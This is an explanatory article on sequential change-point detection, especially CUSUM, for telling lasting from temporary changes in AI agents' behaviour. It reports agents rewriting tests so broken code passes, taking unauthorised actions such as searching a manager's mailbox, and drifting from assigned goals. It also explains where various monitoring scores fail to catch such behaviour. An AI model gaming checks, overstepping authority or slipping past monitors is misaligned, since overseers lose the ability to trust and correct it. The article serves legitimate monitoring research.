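# Sequential change-point detection for telling lasting changes in an agent's behaviour from temporary ones

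## What a lasting change in behaviour means, and how detectors are judged

Sequential change-point detection is the branch of statistics that deals with detecting changes in the process behind a set of data as the data arrive, one observation at a time. It began in factory quality control, and engineers now use it on power networks, internet traffic and epidemics. A recent use is monitoring AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a task through a series of actions, such as tool calls, messages and edits. An agent's behaviour varies from one action to the next even when nothing is wrong, so whoever monitors it has to distinguish lasting changes from ordinary variation and temporary problems.

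Suppose an engineer asks two coding agents to repair the same program, which fails one of its tests. A monitor scores each step, giving higher scores to steps that stray further from the task. At the first agent's twelfth step, its package server stops responding. For four steps the agent repeats the same command and edits files unrelated to the fault, and its scores rise. When the server recovers, the scores fall back. The second agent, at its twelfth step, starts rewriting the test so that the broken program will pass. Its scores rise less but stay up, because nothing in its situation will make it stop. At step fourteen the two agents' scores look much alike, but halting the first would waste a good attempt, while letting the second continue would leave a program that still doesn't work and a test that no longer detects the fault.

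An *episode* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish. The *score stream* is the series of numbers that summarise the agent's behaviour, one per step or one per episode, and the *baseline* is the distribution those numbers follow while the agent behaves as intended. The first agent made an *excursion*, a temporary move away from the baseline. The second made a *departure*, which lasts until someone intervenes. A *change point* is a time at which the distribution of the scores changes. A departure has one change point, when the scores leave the baseline, and an excursion has a second, when they return. The main difficulty is that a live monitor cannot know of the second change point until it has happened, so calling a change a departure is partly a prediction that the scores will not return without intervention.

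Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes the same reduction for systems built on language models: scoring each interaction, estimating how the score behaves under reference conditions, and applying an online rule "to detect persistent departures". Xie also warns that each interaction depends on earlier ones, so the quantity to monitor may be the distribution of the next score given the past. The vocabulary is best learned from the simpler case of independent scores, where the classical theory starts.

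### The running example

All the worked examples use the same numbers. Baseline scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An excursion is four consecutive scores of 1.5, after which the scores return to the baseline. Real scores would vary during an excursion, but fixing them at 1.5 keeps the arithmetic easy. A departure is a permanent shift of the mean from 0 to 1, with the standard deviation unchanged.

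A single score is weak evidence here of whether behaviour has changed. About one baseline score in fifteen is above 1.5. After a departure, about one score in six is still below 0, so it looks better than the average healthy step.

### Why a limit on single scores is slow

The obvious rule is to pick a limit and raise an alarm the first time a score crosses it. This is the Shewhart chart, the oldest method in the field, and its limits are customarily set three standard deviations either side of the baseline mean. In the running example, a healthy score falls outside these limits with probability 0.0027, so a false alarm occurs once every 370 steps on average. After a departure that shifts the mean by 1, the probability rises only to 0.023, and the average wait for an alarm is 44 steps. For a shift of 0.5, the average wait is about 155 steps.

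Tightening the chart's limits to 2.28 would cut the average wait after a departure to 10 steps, but it would also produce a false alarm every 44 steps on average. A guide on the user forum of JMP, a statistics package, gives figures for CUSUM, a detector that accumulates small deviations. It lists an average of 465 steps to a false alarm and 10.4 steps to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Both figures are better than those of the chart with its original limits, so avoiding false alarms does not fully explain why the chart is slow.

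The chart compares each score with the limit and then discards it, so it cannot use the combined evidence of, say, ten scores in a row near 1, which would be a good sign that the mean has moved. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), calls this "information loss". It also reports that, among rules with the same rate of false alarms, the chart has the highest probability of catching a change on the step at which it occurs. That property may be desirable for detecting a large, sudden jump, but it hardly matters for a small lasting shift, which almost no rule catches on its first step.

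*Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test* (2014) shows that the Shewhart chart and CUSUM are the same rule when the average time between false alarms is below a value determined by the two distributions. In the running example, that value is 3.2 steps. Nobody would use a monitor that gave false alarms that often, so in practice it always helps to remember past observations.

### Detectors as stopping rules, and how they weigh evidence

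Every sequential detector, with or without memory, is a stopping rule. After each score, it either raises an alarm or continues, using only the scores so far. The alarm time $T$ is called a stopping time, meaning that the first $n$ scores are enough to determine whether $T = n$. The detector therefore can't use a plot of the finished record, which would easily show where the level moved and that the first agent recovered.

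Most of the detectors weigh each score $x$ by its *log-likelihood ratio*,

$$\ell(x) = \log \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)},$$

where $f_0$ is the probability density of scores at the baseline and $f_1$ the density after the change. In words, it is the logarithm of how much more probable the score is after the change than before it. For a shift in the mean of a normal distribution the ratio takes a very simple form, which the textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* derives; with the numbers of the running example it is just $x - \tfrac{1}{2}$. A score of 1.5 therefore counts $+1$, being about 2.7 times as probable under a departure as under the baseline. A score of 0 counts $-\tfrac{1}{2}$.

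The log-likelihood ratio averages below zero at the baseline ($-\tfrac{1}{2}$ in the example) and above zero after the change ($+\tfrac{1}{2}$). Its running total therefore tends to fall while the agent's behaviour matches the baseline and rise once the behaviour has changed, even when no single score is unusual.

The average size of the upward step has a name, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of $f_1$ from $f_0$:

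$$D(f_1 \| f_0) = \int f_1(x) \log \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\, dx.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence each score contributes, on average, once the change has happened. It is zero only when the scores have the same distribution before and after the change. For a normal mean that shifts by $\mu$ standard deviations, it equals $\mu^2/2$, which is 0.5 for the one-standard-deviation shift in the example. Halving the shift reduces the average evidence per score to a quarter of its value.

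The excursion's four scores contribute $4 \times 1 = 4$ units of evidence for a departure. The first four steps of a real departure contribute 2 units on average, and the average reaches 4 only after eight steps. So for a while, there is more evidence of a departure for the agent that will soon recover.

### Measuring false alarms

The usual measure of false alarms is the *average run length* (ARL), the mean time until a detector raises an alarm when nothing has changed. It is written $\mathbb{E}_\infty[T]$, where $T$ is the time of the alarm and the subscript places the change point at infinity. If the operator restarts the detector after each alarm, the false-alarm rate is the reciprocal of the ARL, so an ARL of 500 steps corresponds to one false alarm per 500 steps without a change, on average.

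A detector with a long average time to a false alarm can still raise one early. When the threshold (the value a detector's statistic must reach to raise an alarm) is high, the time to a false alarm is approximately exponentially distributed, as Xie and colleagues explain for CUSUM and similar detectors. If the mean is 500 steps, the false alarm comes within 500 steps in 63% of cases and within 50 steps in nearly 10%. An operator who restarts such a detector for every 50-step episode should expect it to interrupt roughly one healthy episode in ten.

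A different measure is the *probability of false alarm*, a phrase the literature uses in two senses. In the Bayesian sense, the change point $\nu$ is random with a known prior distribution, and the probability of false alarm is $P(T < \nu)$, the probability that the alarm time $T$ comes before the change. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) shows that if a Bayesian detector raises the alarm only once the computed probability of a change reaches 95%, the probability of false alarm is at most 5%. This depends on the prior being right, and with a new kind of agent nobody may know how soon departures tend to begin.

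Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, use the phrase for the probability that the detector *ever* raises an alarm on a stream that never changes. Limiting this probability is a much stricter standard, because any detector with a finite ARL will eventually give a false alarm on a healthy stream. In their setting, the healthy distribution is not known in advance, so the distribution after a change could itself have been the healthy one. A detector that can run forever without an alarm on every unchanging stream may therefore also never raise one after a real change. The average delay is then infinite, so Saha and Ramdas bound the delay with high probability instead. In their worked example of a shifting mean, the stricter guarantee adds a delay that grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

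### Measuring delay

*Detection delay* is the time from the change point $\nu$ to the alarm at time $T$. Its expected value is $\mathbb{E}_\nu[T - \nu \mid T \ge \nu]$. The expectation is conditioned on $T \ge \nu$ because delay has no meaning if a false alarm has already stopped the detector. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026) makes this point about detecting when a radio transmitter changes its signalling scheme.

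This value depends on when the change happens and what came before it. If a detector accumulates evidence, a few scores that look like a change by chance just before the real one move it closer to its threshold and shorten the delay. After a run of ordinary scores, it starts from its lowest value. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, point out that for a given ARL no detector has the smallest expected delay at every possible change point, so one has to choose what to minimise. The common choice is the *worst-case detection delay*, which is the largest expected delay over all change points and all histories before them.

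Halme and Koivunen simulated a shift in a normal mean from 0 to 0.5, with several detectors tuned to an ARL of 1,000. All the detectors were slowest when the change came at the very start, before they had accumulated any evidence. CUSUM had the shortest delay in that worst case, but the Bayesian detectors were quicker for later changes. The best choice therefore depends on whether an operator is more worried about an agent going wrong immediately or after a long period of good behaviour.

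The field took about half a century to arrive at these measures. Shewhart devised control charts in the 1920s and 1930s, and E. S. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954. Both cared more about ease of use on the factory floor than about theory. The theory grew out of Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s on sequential analysis, the study of tests that stop as soon as the evidence suffices. In the 1960s Albert Shiryaev solved the Bayesian version of the problem. Page had measured delay only for a change already present at the first observation, and Gary Lorden measured the worst-case delay instead. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proposed simple rules that come close to the best possible performance as false alarms become rare, and showed that Page's CUSUM is one of them. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard at every ARL.

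### Why false alarms and delay trade off

Bartroff and Tartakovsky write that trying to detect a change quickly tends to make a detector "trigger-happy". A lower threshold takes less evidence to reach, so both real changes and chance variation can set off an alarm more easily. Xie and colleagues give an example with a shift of only 0.1 standard deviations at observation 500, too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised its alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have allowed faster detection, but it would also have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

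The exchange rate is better than one might fear. As the required ARL grows, the smallest achievable delay approaches

$$\frac{\log(\text{ARL})}{D(f_1 \| f_0)}.$$

The numerator is the amount of evidence needed to make false alarms that rare, and the denominator is the amount that arrives per step. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 4.6 steps in the running example. Halving the size of the departure, however, quadruples the delay. The formula describes a limit and is not accurate to the step. At an ARL of 465 it gives 12.3 steps, whereas the CUSUM in JMP's figures needs 10.4. It predicts the slope better. Halme and Koivunen's simulated delays rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the ARL, at the predicted rate.

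None of these measures accounts for the first agent. The classical theory assumes that the distribution of scores changes once and does not change back. Under its definitions, an alarm during a temporary excursion is not a false alarm, because the distribution did change, even though nobody needed to act. An ARL of 500 therefore does not determine how often a monitor will halt agents that were about to recover. That depends on how often agents make excursions, how far they stray and for how long, which can be learned only by observing real agents.

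## How agents depart from their task, and how behaviour becomes a stream of scores

Agents often stray from their tasks and then return. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 169 tasks in ten phone apps, with at most 15 actions per episode. They mapped each app as a graph of screens and the actions that connect them, and marked the valid routes to each task's goal. A step that leaves those routes counts as a deviation. Of the 3,718 episodes, 1,294 succeeded, and about half of those contained a deviation or a loop. Agents returned after 56% to 86% of their deviations, depending on the model and the instructions. Returning took 1.4 to 2.3 steps on average, so the four-step excursion in the running example would be long by comparison.

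The limit of 15 actions makes excursions look shorter than they are, because an agent that would have returned on its twentieth action is counted as never returning. The rate of return also depends on what counts as straying. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compares two web agents with a human's path through each task, and reports recovery rates of only 31% and 36%. An agent that finds another valid route has no reason to rejoin the human's path, so some of those deviations were probably harmless. The agents and tasks differed too, so the definition of straying may explain only part of the gap.

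### When a departure starts

Researchers usually call a departure *drift*, though many use the word for excursions as well. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, define its onset exactly. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of all action sequences that would complete the task properly, and let $x_i$ be what the agent did at step $i$. Drift starts at step $d$ if

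$$x_i \equiv g_i \ \text{ for all } i < d, \text{ for some } g \in \mathcal{G},$$

$$x_i \not\equiv g_i \ \text{ for some } i \ge d, \text{ for every } g \in \mathcal{G},$$

where $\equiv$ means that two actions are equivalent for the purposes of the task. In words, the agent was following some acceptable path until $d$, and from then on it fails to keep to any.

The definition allows the agent to return to the task later. An agent following an attacker's instructions may, for instance, make a few calls that also happen to serve the user. But because one mismatch is enough, both brief and permanent departures can satisfy the definition. El Hamraoui and colleagues distinguish the two by their causes. A one-off misstep is unlikely to happen again if the agent restarts from an earlier point, whereas a document containing a malicious instruction will mislead the agent each time it reads it. Their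 recovery method assumes that every step after the onset is off-task, so there is a single change point, as in the classical theory.

### Experiments on goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured how far agents move away from an assigned goal when something in their surroundings pulls them towards another. The agent manages an investment fund in a simulation where each step is one trading quarter. Its instructions might tell it to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, while emails and news articles argue for profit. Every stock suits one goal or the other, so each purchase shows which goal the agent is pursuing. The drift score is

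$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e),$$

where $\phi_e$ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks suiting its assigned goal, and $\phi_b$ is the same share in a comparison episode without pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. A second score, for drift through inaction, measures how much more of the final portfolio is in the wrong stocks than in the comparison episode.

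The four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, are now old. When the instructions only stated the goal, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 quarters of pressure if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" removed most of the drift. In a harder test, the agent first pursued the competing goal as a means to an end, then had to switch back on its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 episodes, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing the competing goal for only 16 steps.

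Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action. Some agents bought the right stocks after the switch but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. A monitor that scores each action would not detect this drift, because every action the agent takes is correct.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted in 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after a 30-step episode in which the older model had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash took on the drift and generally made it worse, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a second simulation, where agents set the order of the queue in an emergency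 room, most models recovered from the same kind of handover, so the effect depends heavily on the setting.

Inherited drift is hard for a change detector to handle because the new agent's behaviour is wrong from its first step. A monitor that estimated its baseline from those first steps would treat the drifted behaviour as healthy.

Menon and colleagues also replaced Arike and colleagues' cumulative score, in which early mistakes persist, with one that measures the current state of the portfolio. Suppose an agent with the same budget every quarter buys only the wrong stocks for four quarters and only the right ones for the next 26, while the comparison episode is perfect. The cumulative score is 1 after four quarters, 0.4 after ten and still 0.13 at the end. Menon and colleagues' score returns to zero once the agent has moved all its money into the right stocks. This score is better for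 telling temporary excursions from lasting departures, because a detector that accumulates evidence would count the same four bad quarters again at every later step if it used the cumulative one.

Neither experiment shows whether individual agents change gradually or suddenly. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents an instruction and 12 requests in a row, with comments in the code containing arguments against the instruction. In one setting, the instruction was to skip a security check for speed. GPT-5 mini disobeyed more and more often, and by the ninth request it did so in all ten episodes. (This departure was towards caution; a departure need not be towards something harmful.) The averaged curve climbs steadily, but each individual score is either 0 or 1, so ten agents that each switched abruptly at different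 requests would produce the same curve.

### Violations that recur on the same tasks

Agents also overstep without any pressure. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, an agent that has to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for background. The most capable models took at least one unauthorised action in 43% to 61% of episodes. This was a stress test, so these rates do not estimate how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. Two of the 13 models made eight trial attempts at each task, and a task passed the automatic check only if at least two of those attempts triggered a violation.

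Each model attempted every task four times. Three models overstepped in more than half of their episodes. On tasks where one of these models overstepped at least once, it did so in 83% to 86% of attempts on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, overstepped in 57% of episodes. If every task had carried the same risk, it would have overstepped at least once on about 97% of tasks, but it did so on only 66%. Whether an agent oversteps therefore depends largely on the task, and repeated attempts at the same task usually have the same result.

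Agents that collected too much data tended to do so in the first half of the episode, while those that widened the task or continued past its end did so mostly in the second half. One unauthorised action counts as drift here, so the rates do not show how many of the agents later returned to permitted behaviour.

### Whether drift levels off

One might expect an agent's behaviour to get steadily worse as its history grows. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles at a stable level instead. At each turn $t$ of a conversation they compared two models' probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

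$$D_t = D(q_t \| p_t),$$

where $q_t$ comes from the model under test and $p_t$ from GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. They then fitted a straight line to the changes,

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}.$$

A negative slope $b$ means a high divergence tends to be followed by a fall. Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a restoring force that pulls the divergence back towards the level $-a/b$.

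The slopes were negative, at −1.05 for one Llama model and −1.43 for another. But pure noise around a constant level would also give a slope of −1. The divergence at each turn would then be independent of the last, so a high value would probably be followed by a lower one without any force pulling it back. The results do count against runaway growth, at least in short conversations. One of the two tests lasted eight turns, and in the other the models under test played customers talking to an agent, so that test didn't measure the agent's own drift.

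If scores rise and level off at a new value, that is a departure, because they have not recovered. Reminding the models of their goal lowered the average divergence in the customer conversations by 6% to 12%, which is consistent with a lasting offset that only intervention reduces.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) reports far more dramatic failures. Agents managed a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages per episode. In one episode, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly assumed that its orders had arrived, failed to stock the machine, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept coming out of its account. Every model strayed from the task in some episodes, and agents rarely recovered from such loops. These were early-2025 models, and newer ones may do much better.

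Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, simulated 847 workflows and reported what look like the most complete figures on long-term drift. In the simulation, drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, then accelerated, and reduced task success from 87% to 51%. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how quickly deployed agents change.

### From a trajectory to a score

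None of these experiments could apply a detector directly to what an agent did, which is a long record of text, commands and replies. In Xie's framework, the record of each interaction has three parts,

$$X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t).$$

Here $P_t$ stands for everything the model was shown, $R_t$ for its reply or action, and $U_t$ for whatever came back afterwards from a person, a tool or the surroundings. When the package server fails in the coding example, $P_t$ contains the task and the log of earlier steps, $R_t$ is the command to install a package, and $U_t$ is the error message. A score function $\phi_t$ turns this into a number,

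$$S_t = \phi_t(X_t, \mathcal{F}_{t-1}),$$

where $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ stands for everything recorded before step $t$. The function needs the earlier record because the same action can be sensible or worrying depending on what came before it. Trying to install a package is normal, but trying for the fifth time after four identical failures isn't.

The scores also depend on one another. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, expect errors to cluster because "a confused agent tends to stay confused". This is why Xie advises judging each score in light of earlier ones. Suppose that each baseline score in the running example depends only on the one before, with a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$. After a score of 1.5, the expected next score is 0.75, so a second 1.5 is much less surprising than the first.

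Dependence of this kind reduces how much each new score adds. For a lasting shift in the mean, the average evidence per score is multiplied by

$$\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho},$$

which is one third when $\rho = 0.5$. The theoretical delay at an ARL of 465 then rises from about 12 steps to about 37. A monitor that treated such scores as independent would overestimate its evidence and raise more false alarms than its designer intended.

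### Choosing the score

The choice of score decides which departures a detector has any chance of finding. The main candidates compare as follows.

| Score | Cost | Lag | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and failed calls | Almost none | None | Wrong actions that succeed |
| Tool-call patterns | Almost none | A few steps, to fill a window | Misuse of the usual tools |
| Fixed rules for known violations | Almost none once written | None | Violations nobody anticipated |
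| Embedding distance | A small model call per step | Very short | Small edits that reverse the meaning |
| Prediction surprise | A pass through a reference model per step | Short | Wrong actions the reference model also expects |
| Judge ratings | A language-model call per step | Short, but longer for long records | Whatever the judge misreads or is not shown |
| Task outcome | Depends on how one checks the result | The whole episode | How the agent reached the result |

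Counting errors would make the first coding agent, which recovers, look worse than the second, which rewrites the test. The first produces a burst of errors while its server is down. The second makes its change without a failed command, and the errors from the broken program stop.

Tool-call patterns have a similar weakness. Khanal and colleagues measured the entropy of the tools an agent used in its last five calls,

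$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of calls that went to tool $i$. Five calls to five different tools give $H = 1.61$, and five calls to the same tool give 0. They flagged a "meltdown" when the entropy was high and had also jumped, and the second condition was meant to spare agents that were legitimately exploring. Among the strongest of the ten models they tested, up to 19% of episodes met both conditions. However, their description of a meltdown includes looping over the same calls, and an agent that repeats one call has the lowest possible entropy. The second coding agent would pass as well, because it reads, edits and tests just as an honest agent does.

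An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The distance between the embeddings of an agent's current output and its usual output can reveal a change of topic or style, but it is much less suited to catching a change in one decisive word. In one of Saebo and colleagues' tests, the difference between obeying and disobeying was whether a line of code read `anonymize=False` or `anonymize=True`. Changing that word would hardly change the embedding of a long file.

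Prediction surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a reference model gives to the agent's action. Dongre and colleagues' divergence is closely related, but it compares the full distributions of the agent and the reference model, so it requires access to both models' probabilities. The reference model reads the same history as the agent, so it may drift too. Menon and colleagues found that several models picked up drift from the history they were given. If this happens to the reference model, the agent's wrong actions will receive low surprise scores. Scores can also be misleading when a task is legitimate but unfamiliar to the reference model, because the agent's actions can then score very high.

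A judge, a language model that scores another system's behaviour, is the only candidate here that could be expected to detect the rewritten test without a rule written in advance. However, its scores are noisy. Saebo and colleagues found simple pattern matching more reliable than their judge, although their tasks forced a yes-or-no choice that a pattern could detect. A rule needs less computation and gives more consistent scores when it can capture the behaviour. Cao and colleagues also used rules to find violations, but acknowledge that agents may have found unauthorised routes that the rules did not cover.

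Task outcomes are the scores that operators care about most, but they leave out much of an agent's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of Cao and colleagues' tasks while overstepping in 57% of episodes, though the judge of success saw the record with the violations removed, so this gap partly reflects how the researchers defined success. In business simulations, even a running total of money can mislead. In the best Claude Fable 5 episode in *CEO-Bench* (2026), the agent started with \$1 million, was down to about \$626,000 by day 30 as it invested in growth, and ended with \$12.6 million. A monitor watching the cash balance might well have halted it. In *AhaBench* (2026), by contrast, the final figure did not reflect a long period of losses. The model Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro finished with an average profit of \$495, but it had spent so long at a loss that its profit averaged over time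 was −\$10.

Rath's Agent Stability Index averages twelve measures, including tool choice, embedding similarity, error patterns and how often humans step in, and signals drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. In the simulations the index started at about 0.94, so it had to fall by about 0.19 to reach that threshold. No measure has a weight above 0.10, so one could collapse completely without triggering a signal if the other eleven stayed the same. Averaging suits the detection of broad deterioration, but for a specific violation it is better to monitor the relevant score separately.

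### Two clocks

A monitor can count time in steps within an episode or in episodes over days and weeks. Counting steps allows an operator to stop an agent before it finishes, but each episode supplies few scores. Suppose an agent on one of the 15-action phone tasks departs at its sixth action, and its scores shift by one standard deviation, as in the running example. Ten scores remain, which provide 5 units of evidence on average if they are independent. At an ARL of 465, CUSUM needs 10.4 steps to detect such a shift, so the alarm would come around the end of the episode. A shift of three standard deviations provides 4.5 units per step and takes only a step or two to detect. In short episodes, a score that widely separates healthy from unhealthy steps therefore matters more than a sophisticated detector.

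The second clock can reveal much smaller changes. An operator might run agents that complete 200 episodes a day, each with one score, and accept a false alarm every 90 days, or 18,000 episodes. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations gives only 0.02 units of evidence per score, so the theoretical delay is about 490 scores. The operator collects that many scores in about two and a half days, whereas few single episodes last 490 steps. However, hundreds of faulty episodes finish before the alarm.

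Running an agent for longer can produce many step-level scores but few episode-level ones. Backlund and Petersson's vending-machine episodes ran to as many as 2,000 messages, which is plenty for a step-level detector, but each model completed only five episodes.

Separate episodes usually start with a fresh context, so their scores should depend on each other less than the scores of neighbouring steps do. But they do depend on which tasks arrive. Suppose an agent oversteps in 86% of attempts at one kind of task and never on the others. If that kind grows from 20% to 30% of the workload, the rate of overstepping rises from 17% to 26% although the agent hasn't changed. Switching to a stricter judge would also raise the measured rate without any change in the agent.

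The clock also affects what counts as a departure. The coding agent that rewrote its test departed from its task for the rest of that episode. But if the next episode goes well, the episode-level stream contains one bad score followed by a return to normal, which is an excursion. An agent that has taken the same unauthorised shortcut since its first day of use has no change point on the slow clock. Its violations are part of the baseline, so a change detector that learned the baseline from those episodes will not find them.

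## How CUSUM adds up small deviations

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, detects a departure that may begin at any step. For each possible starting step, it adds up the log-likelihood ratios from that step onwards, and it keeps the largest total. The monitor raises an alarm once that total is high enough. If an operator knew that a departure could begin only at step 12, the monitor would need only the total from step 12 onwards.

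### From many possible change points to one total

Let $x_i$ be the score at step $i$ and $\ell(x_i)$ its log-likelihood ratio. By step $t$, the evidence that the distribution changed at step $j$ is the sum of the ratios from $j$ to $t$. The CUSUM statistic is the largest of these sums:

$$S_t = \max_{1 \le j \le t+1} \ \sum_{i=j}^{t} \ell(x_i).$$

The choice $j = t+1$ means that no change has happened yet. Its sum is empty and equals zero, so $S_t$ is never negative. (From here on, $S_t$ stands for the detector's total and $x_t$ for the score.)

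This looks expensive, because the number of starting steps keeps growing. But a new score adds the same amount to every sum already under way, so it can't change their order. The best starting step remains the best until its sum falls below zero, at which point it is better to start afresh. As Xie and colleagues note, the whole maximisation therefore reduces to

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\ S_{t-1} + \ell(x_t)\big), \qquad S_0 = 0,$$

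and a monitor has to store only one number per stream.

For a normal mean that rises by $\delta$ standard deviations, $\ell(x) = \delta\,(x - \delta/2)$. Dividing by $\delta$, which only changes the units of the threshold, gives the form that most engineers use:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - k), \qquad k = \delta/2.$$

CUSUM raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches the threshold $h$. In the running example $\delta = 1$, so $k = 0.5$ and the two forms are identical. Machine-learning libraries include a closely related method called Page–Hinkley.

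Page derived the rule differently, as *Change Detection Algorithms* describes. He proposed repeating Wald's sequential test, restarting it each time the result favoured the baseline and stopping the first time it favoured a change. Restarting as soon as the total drops to zero produces the same recursion.

### What the allowance, the floor and the threshold do

The number $k$ is the *allowance*, the amount by which a score may exceed the baseline mean without counting as evidence. Without it, the total would be a random walk whose variance grows at every step (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*), and it would eventually cross any threshold. With $k = 0.5$, the average healthy step lowers the total by 0.5. At $h = 5$, a detector with no allowance would give a false alarm about every 38 steps, compared with about every 938 steps when $k = 0.5$.

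The floor at zero prevents a long run of good behaviour from delaying a later alarm. After 100 healthy steps, a total with no floor would average −50. A departure that added 0.5 per step would then need 100 steps to bring the total back to zero. With the floor, an agent that has behaved well for a thousand steps is no further from an alarm than one that has just started.

The threshold $h$ is the net evidence that an alarm requires, so it sets the balance between false alarms and delay.

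The same recursion works for yes-or-no scores, such as whether an agent broke a rule in an episode. Suppose the healthy rate of violations is 5% and the operator wants to detect a rise to 20%. With the formula that Bourazas gives for yes-or-no data, $k$ is 0.11. Each violation then adds 0.89 to the total and each clean episode subtracts 0.11, so about eight clean episodes cancel one violation. Because the total changes in fixed steps, the operator can achieve only certain ARLs.

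### The running example, step by step

With $k = 0.5$, $h = 5$ and $S$ starting at zero, each of the excursion's four scores of 1.5 adds 1, so $S$ climbs to 4 and stays below the threshold $h$. The agent then recovers, and eight average healthy steps bring $S$ back to 0. A departure adds only 0.5 per step on average, but it persists, so $S$ reaches 5 after about ten steps.

| Steps since the scores moved | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
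|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ in the excursion | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $S$ in the departure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (alarm) | – |

After six steps, both totals are 3. A monitor that used only the current value of $S$ could not tell which agent is recovering.

These are average paths, and real ones are much more irregular. Bourazas works through a series whose mean rises by 0.45 standard deviations at the eleventh observation. CUSUM raises an alarm on the third observation after the change, although Siegmund's formula, introduced below, gives an average of about 22 for that design. The alarm came early because the total had already reached 1.6 by chance when the mean changed, and two of the next three observations were above 2.

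Chance also makes an alarm during the excursion more likely than the table suggests. At the baseline, $S$ is at 1 or above about a fifth of the time, and an excursion that begins then triggers an alarm by its fourth step. Even when $S$ starts at zero and peaks at 4, in about one case in five ordinary variation carries it over the threshold before it falls back. Over all starting points, roughly two in five of these excursions would cause an alarm. Raising $k$ or $h$ would let more of them pass without an alarm, but would slow the response to departures.

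CUSUM does not favour lasting changes over temporary ones. Baron and Malov (2025) point out in *Practical Properties of the CUSUM Process* that the highest value $S$ has reached so far is also the likelihood-ratio statistic for a *transient* change, one that began at some step and ended at a later one. An alarm is therefore evidence that the scores left the baseline, but it does not indicate whether they will return.

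When the alarm is raised, the estimated start of the change is the step after $S$ was last at zero. This estimate can be well off. In an example in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, the mean rises by 1.3 standard deviations at the eighth observation and the alarm comes at the twelfth. $S$ was last at zero at the first observation, so the estimated change point is the second, six observations too early. The chapter also estimates the size of the shift as $k + S/N$, where $N$ is the number of observations since the last zero. This gives 1.04 standard deviations, which is too low partly because the average includes six observations from before the change.

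### Calculating the ARL and the delay

The statistician David Siegmund derived an approximation that gives both figures. Let $\Delta$ be the average change in the total per step before applying the floor, which is the mean of the scores minus $k$. For scores with a standard deviation of 1, the average number of steps until an alarm is about

$$\frac{e^{-2\Delta H} + 2\Delta H - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad H = h + 1.166.$$

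The added 1.166 corrects for overshoot, since the total moves in jumps and usually goes past the threshold. When $\Delta = 0$, the formula becomes $H^2$.

With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, $H$ is 6.166. At the baseline $\Delta = -0.5$, and the formula gives

$$\frac{e^{6.166} - 6.166 - 1}{0.5} \approx 938.$$

After the departure $\Delta = +0.5$, and it gives

$$\frac{e^{-6.166} + 6.166 - 1}{0.5} \approx 10.3.$$

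So the ARL is about 938 steps and the mean delay about 10.3, counting the score that triggers the alarm.

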